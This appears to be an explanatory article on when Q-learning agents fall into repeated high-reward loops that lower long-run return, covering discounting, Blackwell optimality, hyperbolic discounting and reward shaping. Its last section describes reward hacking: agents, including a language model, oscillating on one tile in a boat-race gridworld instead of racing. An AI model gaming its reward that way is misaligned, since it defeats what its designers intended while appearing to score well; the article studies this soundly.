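# Can Q-learning agents be caught in addiction-like loops by a short-term reward that lowers long-run return?

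## Q-learning, long-run return and the meaning of an addiction-like loop

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards and penalties instead of worked examples. The program, or *agent*, acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that have scored well. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, is among the best-studied reinforcement learning methods. Under the right conditions, it provably learns the behaviour that earns the most reward in the long run. Yet researchers have built small simulated environments in which Q-learning agents repeatedly choose an option that gives a high immediate reward but loses more reward later, and some of them have called this addiction. Whether such an agent has learned wrongly or is doing exactly what its settings imply depends on what it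 computes.

### States, rewards and return

At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a square on a grid. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number, negative for a penalty) and arrives in a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. In the standard setting, the Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

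The *return* is the sum of the rewards an agent collects over time. Most algorithms use the *discounted return*, in which later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, gamma (γ), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight when γ = 0.9, but only about 0.1% when γ = 0.5. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, but it also determines how much a distant penalty can affect the return.

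In a simple example, an agent can take either a harmful or a modest action from a state called Start. The harmful action gives an immediate reward of 10 and leads to a state called Aftermath, where the only available action gives a reward of −12 and leads back to Start. The modest action gives a reward of 1, followed by a step that gives no reward and leads back to Start.

### The Q-learning update

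A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of the discounted return from taking an action in a state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, Q-learning revises one such estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. max Q(s′, b) is the agent's highest estimate for any action b available in s′. The bracket is the *prediction error*, the difference between the action's value calculated from this step and the agent's previous estimate. The *learning rate*, alpha (α), is the fraction of that error added to the previous estimate in each update.

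Suppose that α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. The agent takes the harmful action and receives 10. The estimate for Aftermath is still zero, so the prediction error is 10 and the harmful action's Q-value rises to 1. The next step gives a reward of −12 and returns the agent to Start, where the highest Q-value is now 1. The prediction error is −12 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = −11.1, and the estimate for Aftermath drops to −1.11. When the agent takes the harmful action again, the update target is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.11), or about 9. The action's Q-value therefore rises from 1 to 1.8, because the estimate for Aftermath still reflects only a small part of the penalty.

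The correct Q-values in this world are about 3.5 for the harmful action and 5.3 for the modest one. At this point the harmful action's estimate is still below its correct value, but it is higher than the modest action's estimate because the agent has never tried the modest one.

For this reason Q-learning needs exploration. Under the common *epsilon-greedy* policy, the agent acts at random on a fraction epsilon (ε) of steps, called the *exploration rate*, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes the lower-rated one on 5% of steps. As *Reward Machines* (2020) points out, Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, meaning it can learn from experience generated by any policy, including these random actions.

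### Tables, networks and policy gradients

The original form of Q-learning stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each state-action pair, so a world with 22 states and nine actions needs 198 entries. A game seen as raw pixels has far too many states for a table, so practitioners use a neural network that takes the state as input and computes the Q-values. The best-known design is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Training pushes the network's outputs towards the same targets as the update above, but adjusting the estimate for one state now shifts the estimates for others.

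Q-learning's convergence guarantees are weaker when a neural network replaces the table of value estimates. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) compares the table with an approximator simpler than a neural network, a weighted sum of features. Under the paper's assumptions, the table's estimates converge to the optimal values, while the approximator's weights converge only to a bounded region. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it a practical pitfall to assume that convergence for tables carries over to neural networks.

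Several experiments on addiction-like behaviour use *policy-gradient* methods instead of Q-learning. These methods adjust the parameters of the policy itself in the direction that raises expected return, rather than picking the action with the highest estimated value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the most widely used *on-policy* algorithm, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026). On-policy algorithms learn from experience that the current policy has just collected. PPO uses each batch for several rounds of adjustment and then discards it. Methods that learn values can reuse old experience, which may reduce the data needed by an order of magnitude, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

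Any competent learner, whether PPO or Q-learning, should end up in a loop that is the best policy for the reward and discount factor in use. But if slow or faulty learning produces the loop, a result with PPO may be weak evidence about Q-learning.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates of tabular Q-learning converge to the true optimal Q-values with probability 1. The proof covers a finite world with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, and it rests on these conditions:

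- The agent can observe the state, and that state is enough to fix the average reward and the odds of each next state.
- It keeps its estimates in a look-up table.
- It tries every action in every state without end.
- For each pair of state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition requires the steps to stay large enough in total to overcome any bad start, but to shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. A rate of 1/n at the nth update of a state-action pair meets both requirements. A fixed rate such as 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates keep fluctuating around the right values when rewards or transitions are random.

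The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can be very slow. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) shows conditions under which, with learning rates of 1/n and γ above one half, the mean squared error shrinks no faster than 1/n^(2(1−γ)). For γ = 0.9 that is 1/n^0.2, so halving the mean squared error takes at least 32 times as many updates. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) gives an example of moving around a graph with γ = 0.8, where the output of standard Q-learning is still worthless after a million samples.

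Better learning-rate schedules considerably reduce the number of samples Q-learning needs. With such schedules, *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) derives a sample requirement that grows with the number of state-action pairs and with 1/(1−γ)^4, so moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten thousand at the same accuracy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the state of the art, and notes that methods which first build a model of the world need fewer samples by a factor of roughly 1/(1−γ). These counts assume that every pair receives a fresh sample in every round, which is not the case for an agent that must reach a state before it can learn about it.

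To act well, the agent only needs its estimates to be in the right order, which may happen long before they are exact. In the small world above, the modest action leads by a margin of 1.8.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a high undiscounted return. Watkins and Dayan's learner finds which actions are best "judged by long-term discounted reward", and γ determines how much later rewards count. An agent with γ = 0.5 can meet all the theorem's conditions, converge to the correct Q-values for that γ, and still settle permanently on the harmful action.

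### Two published definitions

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018), which adds a "drug" seed to the game of Snake, defines addictive behaviour as the compulsive pursuit of courses of action that may maximize short-term reward but work against maximizing long-term cumulative reward. It expresses this as two inequalities, in which the state that follows the drug has a lower value than the state that follows the alternative, but the drug has the higher Q-value.

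The inequalities do not quite match the verbal description. A Q-value includes discounted future rewards, so if the estimates are correct, an action that satisfies both inequalities gives up some future value for a larger immediate gain and is the right choice for maximizing discounted return. The conflict with "long-term cumulative reward" arises only because Behzadan and colleagues state the agent's objective as the undiscounted sum of rewards, while their learner discounts with γ = 0.9. The inequalities also describe a single decision, so taking a drug once would satisfy them.

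Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019), in *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, follow clinical usage in defining addiction as the repeated execution of stereotyped actions despite their adverse consequences. This definition adds repetition and no longer refers to the agent's objective. They were wary of discounting for the reason given above. If an agent discounts heavily, they write, behaviour that disregards long-term harm "would be formally optimal", and so would not reproduce the sense of being unable to stop. In a simulated 22-state world where harm follows a large reward, they therefore looked for agents that fail to explore, represent or evaluate that harm. They count an agent as addicted if it visits the state with the large reward more often than the healthy state over the whole run.

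The weak point here is the term "adverse", which is undefined without a comparison. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) uses a more purely behavioural measure of addiction, the share of time an agent spends on a "drug" tile. This share is easy to measure, but the tile's bonus is part of the agent's training reward, so a high share could simply be good performance.

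The accounts have enough in common to support two working definitions. A *harmful option* gives a larger immediate reward than the alternative but lowers long-run return. An *addiction-like loop* is the repeated choice of a harmful option. Both terms refer only to behaviour and don't imply craving or experience.

### Three yardsticks for harm

"Lowers long-run return" needs a measure, and the candidates can disagree. In the small world each choice takes two steps and ends back at Start, so it is enough to compare single rounds:

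| Yardstick | Harmful action | Modest action |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, γ = 0.5 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 1 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 10 − 10.8 = −0.8 | 1 |
| Undiscounted return | 10 − 12 = −2 | 1 |
| Average reward per step | −1 | 0.5 |

Q-learning is designed to maximize the agent's own discounted return, so it is fair to say that the learner has failed only if it falls short on that measure. Undiscounted return counts a penalty equally whenever it arrives. In a task without an end, that sum may be infinite, and average reward per step can be used instead. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in general as training an agent to increase its long-term average reward. The harmful action lowers undiscounted return or average reward at any γ, including values at which choosing it maximizes the agent's discounted return.

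The remaining standard for judging a loop is what the designer wanted, which any reward function may fail to express. Prasad's drug tile gives a bonus that can add up to more than the one-off reward for reaching the goal. An agent that stays on the tile and never reaches the goal may then get the highest return available, discounted or not. Such a loop is harmful only by the designer's standard, and calling it addiction without saying so could lead readers to think that the agent has lowered its own return.

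An agent that takes a large reward once, loses more later as a result, and never goes back has chosen a harmful option but is not in a loop. A learner that meets the conditions of the convergence theorem must keep sampling the harmful option occasionally, so a few visits are not evidence of a loop unless they are clearly more frequent than random exploration would produce. An agent that a single bad choice traps permanently in a low-reward state is unlucky or short-sighted, but not addicted in this sense.

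The other case is an agent that pulls a lever for 5, loses 6, and pulls it again, in a room where every other action would leave it worse off. The lever is not a harmful option, because the agent has no better one, even though its behaviour seems to fit the clinical wording by being repetitive and having adverse consequences. Repetition alone is not a symptom either. The healthy agents in the simulation by Ognibene and colleagues also repeat a cycle, collecting a reward of 1 and starting over.

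### Four causes

An agent can satisfy the definition for quite different reasons, and the convergence theorem helps to tell them apart.

An *optimal loop* is the best policy for the reward function and discount factor the agent was given. It can occur even when every condition of the theorem holds, and more training only strengthens it. To remove it, someone has to change the reward function, the discount factor or the environment.

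A *learning failure* is a loop that the agent stays in even though another policy would score higher on the agent's own objective. The theorem describes learning in the limit of endless trials, but real runs stop early, explore too little or use methods it does not cover. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how to establish that the fault lies with the learner. Metoyer gave PPO agents in a door-and-key task an additional reward for relieving simulated needs, and an easy action that reset those needs directly. Two of 80 runs learned the task with this action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. An episode that leaves the task unsolved can earn a total reward of at most 0.75, and for each of 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a solution that earned more, so the reward favoured solving the task. His agents' choices stayed close to random, so the result is clear evidence of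 a failure to learn but does not closely resemble compulsion.

Harm can also be hidden from the agent or result from its own later actions. If the state leaves out something that determines the penalty, such as how many times the agent has already indulged, the theorem's first condition fails and the estimates blend different situations. The "max" in the update values the next state as though the agent will act as well as possible from there on, so the Q-values leave out any loss from acting worse than that.

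Finally, the learning signal itself may be altered. In neuroscientist A. David Redish's 2004 model of drug addiction, as Behzadan and colleagues summarize it, the drug produces a positive prediction error that no change in the estimates can cancel. In ordinary Q-learning, the error shrinks as the estimate approaches the true value, but in Redish's model each dose raises the estimate again, however much experience the agent has.

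## When the harmful option is optimal: discount factor, reward size and delay

Whether a harmful loop is optimal depends on the rewards, their timing and the discount factor, so simple arithmetic is enough to check before training an agent. The small world in the previous section used fixed numbers, while a slightly more general one shows how much each quantity matters.

### The break-even formula

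An agent in a state called Home has two options. The healthy option gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent at Home for the next step. The harmful option gives a reward of r, then takes the agent through L steps in which it has no choice and loses c per step, and then returns it to Home.

A harmful round lasts L + 1 steps. Its discounted return is r − cS, where S = γ + γ² + … + γ^L is the combined weight of the penalty steps. Over the same L + 1 steps the healthy option pays 1 at once and 1 on each of the L later steps, which is worth 1 + S. Either way the agent is then back at Home with the same future ahead of it, so the option that wins one round is worth repeating forever. The harmful loop is therefore optimal when r − cS exceeds 1 + S, or

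r − 1 > (1 + c)S

The left side is the immediate advantage of the harmful option. The right side is its delayed loss, because on each penalty step the agent loses c and misses the reward of 1 it could have earned at Home.

With r = 5, c = 1 and L = 4, the immediate advantage is 4 and the delayed cost is 2S, so the harmful loop is optimal when S is below 2. S grows with γ and reaches 2 at γ ≈ 0.74, the break-even discount factor. Below that value, an agent with correct Q-values takes the harmful option on every visit to Home. It collects 5 − 4 = 1 over five steps, an average of 0.2 per step, while the healthy option would earn 1 per step.

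A larger reward can make the harmful loop optimal again at a higher discount factor. At γ = 0.9, S is about 3.1 and the loop becomes optimal once r exceeds about 7.2. Without discounting, S is 4 and the threshold is 9. At r = 9 both loops average exactly 1 per step, and above 9 the option is no longer harmful, because it gives a higher return even when later penalties count in full. At γ = 0.9, the loop is therefore both optimal and harmful only for rewards between about 7.2 and 9.

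The table gives the value that r must exceed for the harmful loop to be optimal when c = 1. If r is between the entry for a given γ and the last entry in the same row, the loop is optimal for an agent with that γ but lowers its average reward.

| Penalty steps (L) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 19.9 | 21 |
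| 100 | 3.0 | 19.0 | 126.5 | 201 |

The choice of γ has little effect when the penalty lasts one step but a large effect when it lasts a hundred, because S cannot exceed γ/(1 − γ), however long the penalty lasts. This limit is 1 for γ = 0.5, 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99, so an agent with γ = 0.9 will accept a penalty of any length in exchange for a reward of 20.

Postponing a penalty has a similar effect even when its total stays the same. Suppose the harmful option still gives a reward of 5 and the penalties over the next four steps still total 4, but the whole penalty falls on the last step. The average reward is still 0.2 per step, yet the break-even discount factor rises from 0.74 to 0.80. An agent with γ = 0.77 would learn to avoid the harmful option in the first version but to keep choosing it in the second.

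Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change which option is optimal, because both sides of the inequality are multiplied by that constant. So a "large" reward for the harmful option means one that is large relative to the healthy reward and the penalty. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) use the same fact in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* to turn fractional rewards into whole numbers.

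The learning rate doesn't appear in the condition either. It affects how quickly the estimates approach the correct Q-values, which is a separate cause of loops, but not the values themselves. An experiment in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) is consistent with this. Its agents used a table-based relative of Q-learning to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid. As the rewards became more spread out, the best-performing discount factor rose from 0.938 to 0.969, and the same pattern appeared at different learning rates.

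### Blackwell optimality

At Home, the loop disappears for every γ above the break-even value. In other problems, the harmful option can be optimal only for intermediate values of γ. In one example by Samiei and colleagues, one branch gives an immediate reward of 10, while the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.5 therefore chooses the second branch, gaining 50 and then losing it, while agents with γ = 0.2 or γ = 0.9 choose the immediate 10.

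Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show how to build a problem with only two policies in which the better one alternates as γ rises, any number of times and at any chosen values. Seeing the same behaviour at a few discount factors therefore doesn't prove that it would persist at a higher one.

The optimal policy eventually stops changing as the discount factor approaches 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*, and it also earns the best possible average reward.

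As Grand-Clément and Petrik outline it, the proof starts from the fact that a fixed policy's value in a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. The two policies can change rank only at those values. Because a finite problem has finitely many states and finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, there is a largest such value below 1, and the ranking stays the same for every γ between that value and 1.

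Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the threshold above which every policy that maximizes the discounted return is also Blackwell-optimal. For the Home example with r = 5, this threshold is the break-even value of 0.74.

No fixed discount factor below 1 rules out harmful loops in every problem. A common choice is 0.99, which is also the default in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where agents learn to tune a genetic algorithm. If the harmful option at Home gives a reward of 200 and then −1 on each of the next 1,000 steps, the reward threshold at γ = 0.99 is about 199. The harmful loop is therefore optimal, and the agent averages about −0.8 per step when it could have had 1. The same construction works for 0.999 or any other fixed value below 1. Because S has an upper limit however long the penalty lasts, a reward just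 above the threshold at that limit keeps the loop optimal, and the penalty can then be lengthened until the average reward is far below 1.

A discount factor of 0.99 also makes the harmful loop optimal when r = 8.9 and L = 4, but that loop averages 0.98 per step, so the agent loses almost no reward by choosing it. The loss is more serious when delays are long.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the critical discount factor depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, earlier work found problems with random transitions in which the required foresight, measured by 1/(1 − γ) at the Blackwell threshold, grows like 2^(n/3) for n states, doubling with every three added states. Mathematicians designed these examples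 to be hard. A typical small grid world may have a modest threshold, but a designer would need to check.

Setting γ extremely close to 1 as a precaution means Q-learning needs far more samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* found that larger discount factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable. Samiei and colleagues tested agents on three grid-world tasks. The best values of 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead an agent looks, were 16 to 32 for the first task, 32 to 512 for the second and 128 for the third. In the second task, agents with γ = 1 did worse than those with a slightly lower value. The agents had limited training, so their scores reflect what they managed to learn as well as which policy was best.

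### Average-reward learning

Another remedy is to drop the discount factor and train the agent to maximize its average reward per step. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes this objective as particularly useful for continuing tasks in which a good policy repeatedly revisits the same states, as the agent at Home does.

The closest counterpart of Q-learning is Differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) introduced in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. The agent keeps a running estimate R̄ of the best achievable average reward and subtracts it from each reward it receives. The prediction error becomes

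δ = r − R̄ + max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

The Q-value changes by αδ, as before, and R̄ changes by a fixed multiple of αδ. Each option's value then measures how far the rewards that follow it are above or below the average, and later rewards are not discounted.

An agent stuck in the original harmful loop, with r = 5, c = 1 and L = 4, has an average reward of 0.2. If R̄ equals 0.2, a harmful round scores 4.8 and then −1.2 four times, which adds up to zero, while one healthy step scores 0.8. An agent with accurate estimates will therefore switch to the healthy option. As R̄ then rises towards 1, the score for a harmful round falls towards 4 − 8 = −4. This is the earlier comparison with S replaced by L, the true number of penalty steps.

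Wan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated queue for ten servers. Customers paid 1, 2, 4 or 8 when served, and the agent could accept or reject whoever was first in line. An agent that always accepts gets a reward immediately but can have no server free for a better-paying customer, and it earns about 2.2 per step. Over 80,000 steps, the learners typically improved from about that rate to around 2.6, close to the best achievable rate of about 2.7. The queue resembles the Home problem only mildly, since accepting a low-paying customer can mean missing a better one but brings no penalty.

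Their convergence proof applies only to tabular learning. Among other conditions, it requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state and that it keeps updating every state-action pair. A world with an inescapable low-reward state violates the first condition.

Average-reward learning is also harder to analyse than discounted learning. With γ below 1, each full round of updates shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so they all converge to one solution. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* that without discounting, this shrinkage is no longer guaranteed and the equations have more than one solution. For instance, adding the same number to every value in a solution gives another solution. Earlier guarantees therefore came with caveats that discounted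 learning doesn't need. Tian and colleagues remove several of these caveats with a method that samples from two independent runs, but it only evaluates a fixed policy and does not learn which actions to choose.

Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trained a neural network version of Differential Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout and found that the estimate of the average reward, R̄, could diverge. When values are stored in a table, the prediction error equals the change an update makes to the value estimate, divided by the learning rate. The two can differ in a network, which lets errors in R̄ build up. Using the actual change to update R̄ made it more stable.

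A learner can fall into harmful loops even when its objective rules them out in principle. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Mahadevan found that an older method, R-learning, could outperform Q-learning in a grid world and a simulated robot task when carefully tuned. But it was sensitive to the exploration strategy and could fall into suboptimal cycles.

Average reward is also unaffected by anything that happens in a finite stretch of time, so an agent that goes through the harmful loop a million times and then stops forever scores as well as one that never started. Blackwell optimality distinguishes them, because the early losses still count when γ is close to 1.

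### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

Standard Q-learning discounts by the same factor at every step, which is called *exponential* discounting. A *hyperbolic* curve often fits data from experiments with humans and other animals better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number. The weight falls steeply at first and then more and more gently.

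Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, illustrate the consequence with a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. But after 365 days the second choice becomes the first, and someone who planned to wait may now take the million. This is a *preference reversal*, a change of mind caused only by the passage of time.

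The Home example shows how a reversal can sustain a loop. Let r = 5, c = 1, L = 4 and k = 1. Compared with five healthy steps, a harmful round gains 4 on the first step and loses 2 on each of the next four. For an agent deciding now, the difference is

4 − 2(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 1.4

so it takes the harmful option. For a round that would begin two steps from now, the difference is

4/3 − 2(1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) ≈ −0.2

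and the agent prefers to stay healthy. The same is true of every later round. Its best plan is therefore to indulge once more and abstain from the next visit onwards. When it returns to Home five steps later, the first calculation applies again and it indulges again.

An exponential discounter can't reverse its preference between two options just because they get closer in time. Evaluating the same round from t steps earlier multiplies every term by γ^t, which shrinks the difference between the options' values but never changes its sign. Fedus and colleagues cite a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz that exponential discounting is the only form with this consistency. A tabular Q-learner with a single γ and correct Q-values therefore never breaks a plan to stop, though it may repeat a harmful choice forever.

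Putting the hyperbolic formula into the Q-learning update doesn't produce reversals either. The update applies the formula one step at a time, so with k = 1 it halves the weight of a reward at each step, which over many steps is exponential discounting with γ = 0.5. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, demonstrated this problem in simulation. To solve it, they gave an agent many sub-learners, each with its own discount factor and value estimates, and let them vote on actions. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^t is exactly 1/(1 + t), and the agent as a whole discounts hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues later built a similar combination with neural networks.

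A reversal can be rational. If we read γ as the probability of surviving each step to collect later rewards, and the agent doesn't know the risk, averaging over the possible risks can yield a hyperbolic curve. But, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out, the expected risk falls as time passes without disaster, so preferences should adapt. An agent that lowers its risk estimate as it survives will keep to its original plan. The agent at Home reverses because it starts from the same steep curve on every visit, as though it had learned nothing from surviving so far.

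### Impatience or addiction?

One objection to calling optimal loops "addiction" is that the agent's behaviour never conflicts with its objective. An agent with γ = 0.5 at Home is consistently impatient. It gives little weight to what happens four steps later, plans to take the harmful option on its next visit, takes it when the time comes, and would do so again with full knowledge of the penalty. For this reason, Ognibene and colleagues set aside heavy discounting as an explanation of addiction.

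One practical way to separate the two cases is to test whether the agent would give up a little reward to have the harmful option removed. An exponential discounter with correct estimates never would, since losing an option can't increase its best available discounted return. The hyperbolic agent would, if it predicts its own preference reversal and the removal takes effect from its next visit, because it now prefers to abstain on that visit but predicts that it won't. Giving up reward for such a restriction is closer to what people usually mean by being unable to stop.

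The main reply is that the agent's discount factor may not reflect what anyone wants. Discounting is part of the problem in some applications, as with money that could earn interest, but often it is a technical convenience. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that deep reinforcement learning is generally more stable with γ below 1, even if the real objective contains no discounting. But Naik and colleagues point out that the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved". A designer who cares about total reward but chooses a γ of 0.7 to stabilize training gets an agent that collects 0.2 per step instead of 1.

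They also strengthen the reply with an identity. An agent's expected discounted return, averaged over every step of its loop, equals its average reward divided by 1 − γ. The harmful loop has the lower average reward, so its average return is lower at any discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the harmful loop is worth more only at Home, where the agent chooses between the loops. There it is worth about 4.2 and the healthy loop 2. But the agent in the harmful loop spends only one step in five at Home. In the four penalty states its expected discounted return is about −1.6, −1.2, −0.5 and 1.1, so its average over the whole loop is 0.4. The healthy agent's return is 2 at every step.

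But the agent can act only at that moment, and at Home the harmful option is worth more to it. The objection is therefore right that nothing has gone wrong in the learner, though the identity still supports calling the behaviour harmful and addiction-like. Human evidence doesn't settle whether "addiction-like" is the right term. Kurth-Nelson and Redish report that smokers, problem gamblers and drug abusers discount faster than other people. This suggests that impatience is connected with addiction, but the association doesn't show that impatience alone is enough for addiction.

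If impatience alone sustains the loop at Home with r = 5, agents trained for long enough should end up in it at γ = 0.7 but not at γ = 0.8. A loop that persists at 0.8 needs another explanation. Corridor tests, which offer an agent a small reward nearby or a larger one further away, allow the same kind of comparison.

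## Experiments in which the loop earns the most reward

In several experiments where agents repeat a loop, a better learner would do the same, because the reward function gives at least as much reward for the loop as for the intended task. Calculating the discounted rewards confirms this in some cases, but in others the rewards do not explain the behaviour.

### The boat race

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of small test worlds for studying unsafe behaviour in learning agents. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves left, right, up or down. Each world has a reward function and a *performance function*, a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. The two scores differ in a *specification problem* and are identical in a *robustness problem*, such as a world where a flask of whisky makes the agent's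 later moves mostly random.

The boat race is a specification problem. Its track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, alternating between arrow tiles and corners. Entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow adds 3 to the reward, and every step subtracts 1. The performance function is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves in a 100-step episode. The design copies a flaw in the video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that the game does not directly reward progress around the course.

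An agent that sails laps receives rewards of 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, and so does an agent that repeatedly steps onto one arrow tile and back to the corner. Both collect 50 over an episode, but the performance score is 100 for laps and 0 for stepping back and forth. No policy can earn more reward, because the agent must leave an arrow tile before it can enter one again. According to a comment in the code of DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, other solutions get the same reward as the correct one.

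The two sequences give the same reward at every step, so their returns are equal at every discount factor, and a more patient agent has no more reason to sail. Stepping back and forth is therefore an optimal loop, but it does not lower the agent's return and is harmful only by the designers' standard.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each with γ = 0.99. They ran each agent with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow extends DQN, so it belongs to the Q-learning family, while A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly. Both agents learned to move back and forth on the spot instead of completing the race.

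Moving back and forth between two cells earns the same reward as sailing the course, so the agent probably settles into the two-cell loop because it is easier to learn. The agent starts in a corner next to an arrow tile, and the loop needs good estimates for only two cells instead of eight. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports the same exploit with PPO, in a version with 200-step episodes. Agents trained on the visible reward find the exploit, whereas agents trained on the true score, with γ = 0.9, behave well. The loop appeared with all three algorithms, although they differ considerably, until someone changed the reward.

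A similar loop can arise for a different reason. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models in the boat race for 50 steps without training them on it or explaining its rewards. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop and averaged a reward of 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps and averaged 24.1. Perfect back-and-forth movement or perfect laps would each earn 25, the most the rules allow in 50 steps, so GPT-5-mini was not maximizing reward. In the illustrated episode, it settled into the loop only after step 36.

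### Reward cycles and potential-based shaping

A *reward cycle* is a route that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward, which it can then collect again. Designers often create one by accident when they add a bonus for progress (*reward shaping*). Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm of an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way, so it ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

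Three states are enough to show the problem and the standard repair. An agent can move from A to B and from B to C. At C it can take an exit that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or go back to A. A designer who wants the agent to reach the exit sooner adds a bonus of 1 for each move forwards.

| Move | Task reward | Progress bonus | Potential-based bonus (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
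| B to C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C to exit | 10 | 0 | −2 |

With the progress bonus, every circuit gives a reward of 2. For an agent at C, circling forever is worth γ(1 + γ)/(1 − γ³), which exceeds the exit's 10 once γ is above about 0.94 and reaches about 66 at γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor removed the loop with the harmful option at Home, but here the loop's rewards never stop, so a more patient agent values them more, and setting γ close to 1 as a precaution makes the problem worse.

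Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The last column of the table uses potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and 0 for the exit. Moving forwards still earns a bonus, but going back to A incurs a penalty of 2. The discounted bonuses and penalty for one circuit starting from A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0.

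The same cancellation happens on any route. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. In an endless task with bounded potentials, the first term goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's return from a given state s then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the ranking of policies does not change. At C with γ = 0.9, the exit is now worth 8 and circling forever is worth −2, so the gap is still 10.

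Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward for moving between states can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

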